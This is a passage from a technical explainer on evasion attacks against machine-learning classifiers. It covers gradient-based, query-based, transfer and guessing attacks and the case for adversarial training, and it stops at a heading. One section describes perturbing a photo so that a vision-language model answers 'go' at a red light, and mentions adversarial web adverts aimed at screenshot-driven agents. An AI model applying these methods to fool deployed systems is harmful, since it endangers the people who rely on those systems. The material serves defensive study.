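# Evasion attacks on machine-learning classifiers

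## Why high average accuracy does not stop an attacker

An evasion attack is an attempt to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer by choosing its input, without changing the model or its training data. For example, a spammer might reword an advertisement until it gets past a filter, or someone might wear a wig to get through a face-recognition check. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the idea to a 1988 paper and to work on spam filters in 2004. Research grew rapidly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute misleading inputs for neural networks.

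The NIST taxonomy separates evasion from data poisoning by when the attack happens. Poisoning alters the examples a model learns from, while evasion takes place once the model is in use, when the attacker controls only its inputs. A draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), went out for comment in November and still classifies attacks by stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

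Researchers call an input used in an evasion attack an adversarial example, but they disagree about how much the term covers. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues use it to mean a modified input that resembles some original but gets a different label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines it more broadly as any input that an adversary supplies in order to cause a mistake, whether or not it is a small change to another input. The broader definition is more useful. It covers an unaltered photograph that an attacker picked because the model gets it wrong, and such photographs are enough to defeat a very accurate model. It also fits the NIST taxonomy's own real-world cases better, since those include people who showed a face-recognition service pictures or videos of somebody else.

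### What an error rate measures

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, or the name of the animal in a photograph. Engineers build one by collecting labeled examples and running a training procedure that adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until its labels match the known ones as often as possible. They then freeze the parameters and deploy the model. Most classifiers compute a probability for every label and return the most probable one.

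Engineers test a trained classifier on labelled examples held back from training, called the test set. The share it mislabels is its error rate, *r*. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has a test set of 10,000 images. A classifier that mislabels 200 of them has an error rate of 0.02, or an accuracy of 98 per cent.

A model's average accuracy on a test set predicts its future performance only if future inputs resemble the test set. The usual assumption is that all examples, in training, testing and use, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Identically distributed means that the source stays the same, so next month's photographs show the same mixture of subjects, cameras and lighting as last year's. Independent means that no input depends on any other, so whether the last photograph fooled the model has no bearing on which photograph comes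 next.

When both conditions hold, a classifier with an error rate of 0.02 will make about 200 mistakes on its next 10,000 inputs, scattered at random. That is acceptable for many purposes, such as labeling dogs in a photo album. But the error rate depends on the source of the inputs as much as on the model, and in a security setting the attacker chooses some of those inputs.

### Changing the inputs

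Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, attributes the poor performance of classifiers under attack mostly to their reliance on these two conditions. An attacker who supplies the inputs can break either or both.

Most research has concentrated on attackers who change the distribution, and on a fairly mild way of doing so. The attacker starts from an ordinary input *x* with correct label *y* and adds a perturbation *η*, which gives *x* + *η*. The attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

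maximise *L*(*x* + *η*, *y*), subject to |*η*ᵢ| < *ε* for every pixel *i*

where *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label, and *ε* is the largest change that the rules permit to any one pixel. With a small *ε* a person looking at the new image still gives it the old label. The model often does not. Finding the exact maximum is generally too expensive, so attackers settle for an approximation.

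Researchers usually score a defence by running such an attack from every image in the test set and measuring the share that the model still labels correctly, called its robust accuracy. Goodfellow objects that this score takes the worst perturbation for each starting image but averages over the starting images as though they were drawn at random. Suppose a model has a robust accuracy of 60 per cent on 10,000 images. An attacker given one of those images at random fails six times in ten, but an attacker who can choose the image needs only one of the 4,000 that will work.

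### The test set attack

The attacker can break the independence condition without changing any pixels. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an unmodified input and hopes the model gets it wrong. In Goodfellow's version, the attacker sends unmodified inputs until the model mislabels one, then keeps sending copies of it. If the model is fixed and deterministic (the same input always gets the same label), it mislabels every copy.

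The arithmetic is short. If each fresh input has a probability *r* of fooling the model, the search takes 1/*r* tries on average. Out of *m* inputs in total, the remaining *m* − 1/*r* are all mistakes, so

attacked error rate ≈ (*m* − 1/*r*) / *m*

If an attacker may send 10,000 inputs to the classifier with *r* = 0.02, it takes about 50 tries to find a mistake, and the attacker can send copies of that mistake as the other 9,950 inputs. The classifier still gets 98 per cent of fresh photographs right, but its error rate on the attacker's inputs is about 99.5 per cent.

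To hold the attacked error rate at 5 per cent over 10,000 inputs, a classifier must make the attacker's search fail on 9,500 of them, which requires an *r* of roughly 0.0001. That is two hundred times lower than the classifier above achieves, and it amounts to one mistake on the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

Even this is too optimistic, because the formula treats every search as if it took the average time. Real searches vary. With *r* = 0.0001 and 10,000 tries, an attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of meeting a mistake before the tries run out, and some meet it early. Averaging over all the possible search lengths gives 1 − (1 − e^(−*mr*))/(*mr*) in place of the simple formula, and the two part company just where the defender's position starts to look comfortable:

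| Ordinary error rate | Average search (tries) | Attacked error rate over 10,000 inputs, simple formula | Same, averaged over search lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 50 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0% | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | does not apply | 5% |

The 5 per cent target therefore needs an error rate closer to 0.00001, and a test set of 10,000 images is too small to distinguish a classifier with that error rate from one with an error rate several times higher. The 5 per cent is also an average across attackers with very different results. About nine in ten find no mistakes, while the tenth finds one and, on average, makes the model wrong on half of the inputs they send.

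Against an attacker who can send a million inputs, a classifier with an error rate of 0.0001 is wrong about 99 per cent of the time. For any classifier with an error rate above zero, the error rate under attack approaches 100 per cent as the number of inputs grows. Goodfellow adds that zero error is probably impossible for many tasks because some inputs are ambiguous. He thinks it reasonable to believe that the Bayes error rate, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier, is often well above 0.0001. If he is right, no fixed, deterministic classifier for such a task could be reasonably secure against this attack.

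An attacker does not need expertise to fool a classifier. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of people fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog and does reasonably well on natural images. Some users staged elaborate pictures, such as one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Others just pointed the phone at a granola bar or a traffic cone. These users presumably knew nothing about the model's design or its training data.

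### The threat model

The calculation assumes that any mistake is useful to the attacker, that the attacker can see when one has happened and can easily make 10,000 attempts, and that nobody blocks the same picture when it is submitted thousands of times. Goodfellow presents the test set attack as a toy example. Whether it matters for a given system depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

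An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier makes any error, such as giving a picture of a cat any label other than "cat". A targeted attack needs a particular wrong label, such as "dog". For targeted attacks, Goodfellow roughly estimates the rate of the required error by dividing the overall error rate by the number of classes. With ten classes, an error rate of 0.02 becomes 0.002, so the search takes 500 tries instead of 50, but the attacked error rate over 10,000 inputs is still 95 per cent. In speech recognition, every possible sentence is a separate class, so the estimated rate is almost zero and the test set attack stops being useful. The filters that attackers most want to beat tend to have only two labels, and only one of the two possible mistakes helps the attacker.

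Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. They grant that this is a very strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. In the test set attack, an attacker with a private copy of the model can find an input that it misclassifies without being observed, so the public attack succeeds from the first try.

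The number of attempts an attacker can make, and the risk of each one, can matter more than any property of the model. Goodfellow compares two cases. In the first, an intruder tries to enter a guarded building by wearing patterned glasses that make a face-recognition system mistake the intruder for someone on its list. Each attempt takes place in front of a guard, and a failure may lead to arrest. A low error rate deters this intruder, because almost every attempt fails and the intruder cannot risk many. In the second case, a forger tries to get a fake image past a detector of synthetic media. The forger can upload candidates from anonymous accounts all day and see which ones the detector flags. If the detector misses one fake in a hundred, the forger can expect to get one through after about a hundred uploads. That image can then spread widely, and having passed the check makes it more believable.

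The two cases are more similar than they look. If the building uses a commercial face-recognition product, the intruders can buy a copy and test glasses on it in private. The error rate then measures the share of people who could get in with the right glasses, and the intruders' remaining task is to recruit one of those people.

An attacker's success also depends on who moves first. If the attacker must choose a method before the defender builds the model, the method produces a recognisable kind of input, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the defender must commit first, the attacker can study the finished model and design inputs around it. Gilmer and colleagues think that confusion about this wasted a lot of effort. Researchers proposed detectors for adversarial examples without stating which side moved first, and others then broke them by letting the attacker respond.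 In spam filtering, both sides move repeatedly, and a defence that works against this month's spam has some value even if it fails against next month's.

### What the attacker may send

The remaining part of the threat model is the attacker's choice of input. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five action spaces, which differ in whether the attacker chooses the starting point and in which constraints the resulting input must satisfy.

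The tightest restriction on an attacker is the indistinguishable perturbation. The attacker receives a random input and may change it only in ways that a person could not detect, even with the original alongside. The textbook example is a photograph with faintly altered pixels. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to obey this rule and found no compelling example. Attackers may prefer subtle changes, which give them time or deniability, but if an invisible change fails, they can generally try a visible one. The usual limit on the size of a change, *ε*, is also a poor proxy for invisibility. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most images it counts as a large perturbation.

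In a content-preserving perturbation, the attacker starts from a given input and may change it conspicuously, as long as the content survives. For example, someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match without permission has to get past an automatic copyright check. The stream must still show that match, but the pirate can crop it, add a wide border or film a television screen. Viewers tolerate these changes because they also want the stream to stay up.

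A non-suspicious input can be anything that a person would think is genuine. An attacker might make a television advertisement that sounds innocent to the people in the room but causes their voice assistant to place an order. Gilmer and colleagues concede that the example holds only if somebody is listening and the assistant does not read the order back aloud.

Email spam is a common example of a content-constrained input, because the spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. Unlike the pirate, who has to keep one particular boxing match watchable, the spammer can write an entirely new message as often as necessary. Malware is another example, since its author can rewrite the code freely as long as the program still does its damage.

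When inputs are unconstrained, an attacker can give the classifier anything. For example, a thief who steals a phone that unlocks by face recognition can hold any object in front of the camera, and nobody is there to notice.

The people nearby often determine which space applies. If the guards who watch a face-recognition gate are removed, intruders no longer need disguises that look like real faces, so a non-suspicious attack becomes an unconstrained one with no change to the software. The extra freedom can't hurt attackers, because they don't have to use it. Nearly all the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed nonetheless assumed that the attacker starts from a randomly chosen input and changes it by no more than *ε*. That assumption is closest to the most restrictive of the five spaces, for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no real example.

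### Four responses

One defence is to train the model on worst-case perturbations of its training examples. Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed this approach, called adversarial training, in 2017, and Vassilev and colleagues still list it among the most promising defences. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues use methods that can prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change a given answer.

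Gilmer and colleagues prefer to reduce ordinary errors on natural, noisy and distorted inputs, because they argue that more mistakes can only make a model easier to attack. Goodfellow disagrees in the same paper, arguing that for security, whether errors are easy to find and repeat matters more than how much of the input space they fill.

Some researchers would let the model decline to answer when it is unsure. Goodfellow lists among them Tom Brown and colleagues, who launched a contest in 2018 for defences against attackers with no limit on perturbation size. He expects abstention to be part of any working defence but not to be sufficient, since a fixed model that declines most of the inputs it would get wrong will still get some wrong, and an attacker can reuse one of those. He proposes to keep changing the model after its release, so that an input that worked once may not work again, and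 to limit how often anyone can query it.

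## How attackers find inputs a model gets wrong

The test set attack relies on finding a mistake by chance, while most published methods search for one. Some of these methods need a complete copy of the model, some need only its outputs, and a few need neither.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started the current research with an attack that used a complete copy of the network. They took a photograph that the network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and used a general-purpose optimisation algorithm (L-BFGS) to look for the smallest change that would produce that label. In their best-known examples, the network labelled photographs of several different things "ostrich" after changes too small for people to see. The altered images often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or training data. The search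 was slow because the algorithm had to solve several optimisation problems for each image.

### One step along the gradient

Engineers train a neural network by computing the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. They then adjust every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation can produce a rate for each pixel of the input, so an attacker who has the model can hold the parameters fixed and change the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss.

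Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, which they named the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

Here ∇ₓ*L* is the list of slopes, one per pixel, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. Every pixel with a non-zero slope moves up or down by exactly *ε*. The attack takes about as much computation as one step of training.

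A classifier for four-pixel images is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it computes the score

*s* = 0.5*x*₁ − 0.4*x*₂ + 0.3*x*₃ − 0.6*x*₄

and answers "seven" if *s* is positive and "three" if it is negative. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An image of a seven with pixels (0.6, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3) scores 0.30 − 0.08 + 0.21 − 0.18 = 0.25, so the classifier gets it right. The attacker wants a lower score, so the pixels with positive weights go down and the pixels with negative weights go up. With *ε* = 0.1 the new image is (0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4), which scores 0.07. That is still a seven, but the score has dropped by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.6) = 0.18. With *ε* = 0.15 the drop is 0.27, the score is −0.02, and the answer changes to "three".

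A change of 0.15 is easy to see, but a much smaller change can be enough in a larger image. For an image of *n* pixels whose weights have an average size of *m*, the score drops by *εmn*. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, so *n* = 784. If *m* were still 0.45, an *ε* of 0.01 would lower the score by about 3.5. Under the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, the probability assigned to "seven" would fall from 88 per cent (a score of 2) to about 18 per cent. Each pixel would change by about two and a half of the 255 steps of grey in an ordinary image file.

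Random noise of the same size has very little effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, most of the effects cancel. When the weights are all of similar size, the typical shift is *εm*√*n*, which here is 0.13 instead of 3.5. A model can therefore classify noisy photographs correctly and still fail against this attack, and training on noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with a random plus or minus *ε* at every pixel. It misclassified 86.2 per cent of fast gradient sign examples, compared with 89.4 per cent for a network of the same type trained without noise.

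The 784-pixel example makes the attack look easier than it would be, since training would probably give a larger classifier smaller weights. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a real linear classifier for MNIST threes and sevens with an *ε* of 0.25, raising its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. People can see a change of that size, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and the altered ones stay easy to read. They also attacked GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, and changed its answer on a photograph with far more pixels using an *ε* of 0.007, which is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

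For a linear classifier, the one-step method gives the most damaging change that *ε* allows. The method also worked on neural networks, which aren't linear. The 89.4 per cent error rate above is for a neural network on MNIST at *ε* = 0.25, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with *ε* = 0.1, another network misclassified 87 per cent of the altered images.

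### Many small steps

The one-step method uses the slopes at the starting image as if they stayed the same all the way to the edge of the permitted region. Many modern networks are made of linear pieces joined at bends, and the slopes change at each bend. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, measured where the bends lie. It found that an original image and its fast gradient sign version were usually on different pieces, so the slopes often change before the step ends. It also found more bends along the attack direction than along a random one.

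The remedy is to take a small step, recompute the slopes, and repeat. This is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)) )

The step size *α* is much smaller than *ε*. The projection Π returns the image to the permitted set after each step. If a pixel has moved more than *ε* from its original value, the attacker sets it back to that limit. Pixels below black or above white are set to black or white. The attack usually starts at a random point within the limits, and the attacker can run it again from other points and keep the best result. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with an *ε* of 0.3.

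On the four-pixel classifier, the extra steps would gain nothing, because the slopes are the same everywhere. On neural networks the gain depends on *ε*. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, ran both methods on a small MNIST network as a teaching exercise:

| Largest change per pixel (*ε*) | Accuracy after one step | Accuracy after 20 small steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no attack) | 98.6% | 98.6% |
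| 0.02 | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

For very small changes, the two methods are nearly equally effective, as expected if the network is close to linear over such short distances. At *ε* = 0.30, either one ruins the classifier. Between these extremes, a defender who tested only the one-step attack would badly overestimate the network's robustness, by almost a factor of two at *ε* = 0.15.

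An attack that increases the model's loss in small steps can stop at a local maximum when a higher one exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many widely separated maxima, but the loss was nearly the same at each. They conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that an isolated higher maximum might exist that such attacks can't easily find. Hummel and colleagues also saw little variation between starts. At *ε* = 0.15, five starts gave accuracies between 32.36 and 32.54 per cent.

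Robust accuracy therefore always depends on the attack used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, a defence covered in the next section. The network kept 56.1 per cent accuracy against the one-step attack, 50.0 per cent against seven small steps and 45.8 per cent against twenty. Its true robust accuracy, against the best possible attack within the same limits, is at most 45.8 per cent.

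### The smallest change that works

The two methods above fix the size of the change and do as much damage as they can within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had set, which fixes the wrong label and asks for the smallest change that produces it. They solve

minimise ‖*δ*‖ + *c* · *f*(*x* + *δ*), with every pixel of *x* + *δ* between 0 and 1

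where *δ* is the change and ‖*δ*‖ its size. The function *f* measures how far the model still is from giving the target label. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two. If *c* is too small, the cheapest solution is to leave the image alone. If it is too large, the search rushes to the wrong label and makes a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest *c* that still succeeds, by binary search.

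Most of their improvement came from the choice of *f*. A network first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. Carlini and Wagner's *f* is the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit of the target label, so it reaches zero when the two are equal. They also tried the same difference with probabilities in place of logits. On MNIST, in the set-up they finally adopted and with target labels picked at random, the logit version succeeded every time, compared with 44 per cent of the time for the probability version.

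The reason is that a confident network's probabilities hardly move at first. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight path from an original image to its adversarial version and found that the target's logit rose almost steadily, while its probability stayed near zero and then shot up. For one of the objectives they rejected, the slope at the original image was about a millionth, which gives an optimiser almost nothing to follow. (The steady rise doesn't contradict the finding about bends, since a path can have many slight bends and still be nearly straight.)

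The attacker can also set a margin, *κ*, so that the search continues until the target label leads by at least that much. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attack methods, points out that with *κ* = 0 the result lies barely across the decision boundary, so another slight change may restore the right answer. Even saving the image can do this, because it rounds pixel values to whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images before counting a success, and when rounding undid an attack, they repaired the image pixel by pixel.

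The attacks in "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" need far more computation than a single-step attack. The paper's comparison of objectives used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, or 200,000 steps per attack. The resulting changes were so small that, on a network trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel could be enough to change the classification. The attacks also broke defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the probabilities produced by the first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but the new attacks succeeded on every image.

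### Searching with queries alone

Spammers don't usually have a copy of the filter, but they can open an account with the email provider, send themselves messages and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) turned this situation into a formal problem. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one harmless message that it passes. The attacker wants to change the blocked message as little as possible, and Lowd and Meek measure the change as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. The attacker must find a message that passes and whose sum is little more than the smallest possible for any message that passes. An attack is efficient if the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the number of features.

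Lowd and Meek gave efficient algorithms for attacking linear classifiers, essentially by a series of binary searches. The attacker tries an input halfway between a blocked message and a harmless one. If it passes, the next try is closer to the blocked message, and if it fails, closer to the harmless one. Each query halves the gap, so twenty queries locate the boundary to within about a millionth of the original distance. The attacker then changes one feature at a time and measures how far the boundary moves to find each feature's relative weight.

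With those weights, the attack with the lowest total penalty changes only the feature with the most weight relative to its penalty per unit of change, provided that the feature can move far enough. In the four-pixel example, with equal penalties, that is the fourth pixel. Raising it by a little over 0.42 makes the classifier read the seven as a three. The gradient sign method has to move all four pixels by 0.14, a total of 0.56. It does better only if the limit is on the largest single change.

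In 2010 Nelson and colleagues extended the result to curved boundaries, provided that either the blocked inputs or the permitted ones form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two members stays inside it. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues give the number of queries an attack needs in *Classifier Evasion*. If the blocked set is convex, the number grows roughly in proportion to the number of features *D*. If the permitted set is convex, the best method they knew of needs on the order of *D*⁵ queries. For 784 features that is about 300 trillion, so a formally "efficient" attack can still be useless in practice.

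Evading a linear classifier takes the same number of queries as copying it, but for convex classifiers in general, copying is strictly harder. Making a model difficult to copy therefore doesn't necessarily make it difficult to evade.

The theory has two large gaps. First, it assumes the attacker can query any combination of feature values, but a spammer has to write an actual email, and some combinations correspond to no email. Second, the decision boundaries of neural networks are generally not convex, so a local search may settle on an evasion that changes the input more than necessary. The second gap matters less to attackers than to theorists, because an attacker rarely needs the smallest possible change.

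An attacker learns more from each query if the model returns its scores as well as its labels. Nelson and colleagues note that *D* + 1 queries are then enough to recover a linear model completely. The four-pixel classifier therefore takes five queries. The score for a black image is the constant term, which is zero here, and the score for an image with one white pixel is that pixel's weight plus the constant.

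An attacker can estimate the gradient of a neural network's loss at one image by querying the model. The attacker raises one colour value by a small amount *h*, queries the model again, and divides the change in the loss by *h*. Repeating this for every colour value gives an approximate gradient, which the attacker can use in the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so one gradient takes 3,073 queries, including one for the original image, and a 20-step attack takes about 61,000. To save queries, the attacker can change many values at once in random patterns and average the results. This estimate is less accurate, but the attack often works if most of the signs are right.

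If the model returns only a label, an attacker usually learns nothing from small changes to an ordinary image, because the label stays the same. The attacker therefore works near the boundary between two labels, where small changes do alter the label. To get a picture of a cat labelled "dog", the attacker can start with a picture of a dog and use binary search to blend it towards the cat until the label is about to change. The attacker then tries small sideways steps. If the label is still "dog" after a step, the attacker moves the image closer to the cat again. Otherwise, the attacker tries another direction. Every image the attacker keeps is labelled "dog" but looks a little more like the cat than the last. The attacker can stop when the dog is no longer noticeable or the queries run out.

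### Borrowing another model

In a transfer attack, an attacker who can't risk sending the target thousands of queries that its operator could see builds a substitute model instead. The attacker knows everything about the substitute, so they can privately find inputs that fool it and then send those inputs to the real target. Carlini and Wagner cite transfer attacks to justify assuming that the attacker has a complete copy of the target model, since an attacker without one may be able to train a close enough substitute.

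The success rate of adversarial inputs transferred from one model to another varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial digits from each of several MNIST models on the others, and the share that fooled the second model ranged from 2 to 87 per cent. An attacker with one substitute model and one attempt could not count on success.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes two ways to make attacks built on a substitute model more likely to fool the target. If the target accepts queries, the attacker can send it inputs and train the substitute on its answers. More attacks transfer as the substitute becomes a better copy, so the attacker can raise the success rate by putting more work into it. Without query access, the attacker can look for an image that fools several substitutes at once. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 experiment in which Liu and colleagues altered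 images to fool four large image classifiers, then tested them on a fifth that they had not used to make the images. They repeated this with each of the five left out in turn, and the one left out labelled between 0 and 6 per cent of the images correctly. The changes were not especially small, with a root mean square of about 17 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

Attacks transfer less well when the substitute and the target were trained differently. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3 per cent of clean images correctly, and a seven-step attack with full knowledge of the network cut that to 50.0 per cent. The same attack reduced accuracy only to 64.2 per cent when it was computed on a separately trained copy of the hardened network, and to 86.0 per cent when it was computed on an ordinary network of the same design. An attacker probably needs a hardened substitute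 to fool a hardened model.

Transfer attacks can also expose a defence that only looks strong. Some defences make a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing its mistakes, which Goodfellow calls gradient masking. A transfer attack gets round this by using the substitute's gradients instead. Goodfellow and colleagues may have seen this effect in 2014, when they trained a network on fast gradient sign examples. The network got 17.9 per cent of examples wrong when they attacked it with its own gradients, and 19.6 per cent wrong when they made the examples on an ordinary network. An attacker with full knowledge could also have used the ordinary network, so 17.9 per cent cannot have been the worst case. Gilmer and colleagues call this sort of result hardness inversion and treat it as a sign that the researchers' attack was too weak.

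### Guessing

Some attacks work by trial and error, without gradients or a substitute model. The attacker makes a change to the input that a person would ignore, checks the model's answer, and tries another change if the answer is still right.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened. No attack in the original tests had brought its accuracy below 89 per cent within the permitted *ε* of 0.3, and by 2018 nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues drew a straight line across the digit at a random angle and had the network classify the result. They needed a median of six queries to produce a mistake. If every try had the same chance of success, about one line in nine would cause a mistake. The attack needed no knowledge of the network's parameters, design or training data.

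They also tried altering only the background, which they defined as every pixel more than two steps away from a bright one. The digit stayed intact and legible, but the hardened network got none of these images right.

Both attacks go far beyond an *ε* of 0.3, so neither contradicts the claim that Mądry and colleagues made. But both keep the digit recognisable, which is a constraint an attacker might face in practice. Gilmer and colleagues expected the defence to fail under that constraint because its designers had built it for a different one.

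People also readily tolerate rotations and shifts of an image. Even a one-pixel shift usually exceeds a small *ε* limit, as the previous section noted, but an attacker can try all the rotations and shifts because there are so few. Rotations of up to 30 degrees either way in one-degree steps, combined with shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, give 61 × 49 = 2,989 versions of a picture. Testing them all takes fewer queries than estimating one gradient on CIFAR-10. Changing the rest of the scene can also work. Gilmer and colleagues cite experiments in which moving one object in the background sometimes caused a detector to miss or mislabel other objects.

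Guessing which edits will fool a classifier doesn't always work. Hummel and colleagues took messages that a text classifier had learned to recognise as spam and made a fixed series of edits, swapping letters for digits, adding stray spaces and ending with a friendly phrase. In the examples they show, the classifier never changed its label from spam to legitimate. But they did not use the classifier's answers to choose the next edit, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would do against a spammer who did.

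### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text and writes an answer, rather than choosing from a short list of labels. It writes the answer in tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a logit for every token it could write next. An attacker can therefore adapt the gradient methods by treating each token as a label.

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates this on PaliGemma 2, an openly available model. Given a photograph of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", the model answered "stop". The attack altered the photograph using projected gradient descent on the difference between the logits for "stop" and "go", much like the difference Carlini and Wagner used. After four steps, the logit for "stop" was still higher, at 13.1 to 11.8. By the eighth step, the logit for "go" was higher, at 13.3 to 9.1,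 and after twenty steps "go" was more than 3,000 times as likely as "stop". The same procedure could make the model answer "eject", which the designers of a driving system might never have planned for.

This example used one picture, one question and one fairly small model, and the attacker knew the model and the exact wording of the question. Methods from 2016 and 2017 needed almost no modification here. A model that its owner keeps private is harder to attack, because the attacker would have to estimate the gradients from queries or rely on transfer from another model.

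The attack was also easier because the attacker controlled the whole picture. NVIDIA tried a version that changed only a square patch, as a sticker on a real object or an advertisement on a web page might. The patch worked in the digital image, but it was so sensitive to position, lighting and camera noise that a printed copy would be unlikely to work. Attackers usually address this by moving, rotating and relighting the picture at random during the search, so that they find a patch that works on average across those conditions. A web advertisement avoids most of this difficulty because no camera is involved, and a model that operates a computer from screenshots may receive the advertisement's pixels almost exactly as the attacker drew them.

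## The case for training against worst-case perturbations

In most of computer security, a claim that a system is safe comes with a description of the attacks it covers. A cryptographer might claim that reading a message without the key would take an infeasible amount of computing power. The claim doesn't cover a stolen key, but it is precise enough for other people to test. Mądry and colleagues wanted a similar kind of claim for classifiers. Earlier researchers had shown that their defences stopped particular attacks, but not that they would stop new ones.

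They proposed starting with the guarantee. The defender specifies a set of permitted changes to an input, then trains the model to give the right answer after every one of them. In their experiments, the set contains every change that doesn't alter any pixel's value by more than *ε*.

Limiting the size of the perturbation, *ε*, makes classifiers easier to test. To score a classifier on any image an attacker might invent, somebody would have to look at each image and decide what it shows. Goodfellow points out that a small enough *ε* avoids this work, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat and can keep its label. A computer can then generate and score any number of attacks.

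It is also hard to see how a model could be secure without passing this test. An attacker who can submit any picture can submit a slightly altered one, so a model that fails against small changes also fails against attackers with more freedom. Supporters can therefore treat robustness to bounded perturbations as a minimum requirement, which researchers have yet to meet even for models that sort small photographs into ten classes.

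### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters *θ* that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done as much damage as possible to each example:

minimise over *θ*: average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *S* is the set of permitted changes. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the engineer solves the outer minimisation. If the engineer could bring the inner maximum close to zero for every example, no permitted change to those examples would fool the model.

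Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a neural network, so engineers alternate between them. They attack each image in a training batch with projected gradient descent, then run an ordinary training step on the altered images with the correct labels. They repeat the attack each time an image is reused, because the model has changed since the last one.

Adjusting the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst, so it isn't obvious that this should work. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, if the attacker has found the exact maximum, the engineer can hold that perturbation fixed and the gradient will still give a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because they aren't smooth everywhere and the attacks find only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked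 examples fell steadily during training.

The method is slow because each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps for every update of their CIFAR-10 network, so each update took about eight times as much computation as usual. At that rate, a network that normally trains in a day would take more than a week.

Mądry and colleagues also tried training on the one-step attack, which takes much less computation. With a large *ε*, the network learned to handle the narrow range of images that this attack produces and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. When they trained small networks against the strong attack, some ended up giving every image the same label, although they could learn the task from unaltered images. A robust decision boundary has to avoid a box around each training image, so it can need a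 much more complicated shape than one that only has to pass between the images. For CIFAR-10, they made the layers of their network ten times wider.

### Certificates from a noisy vote

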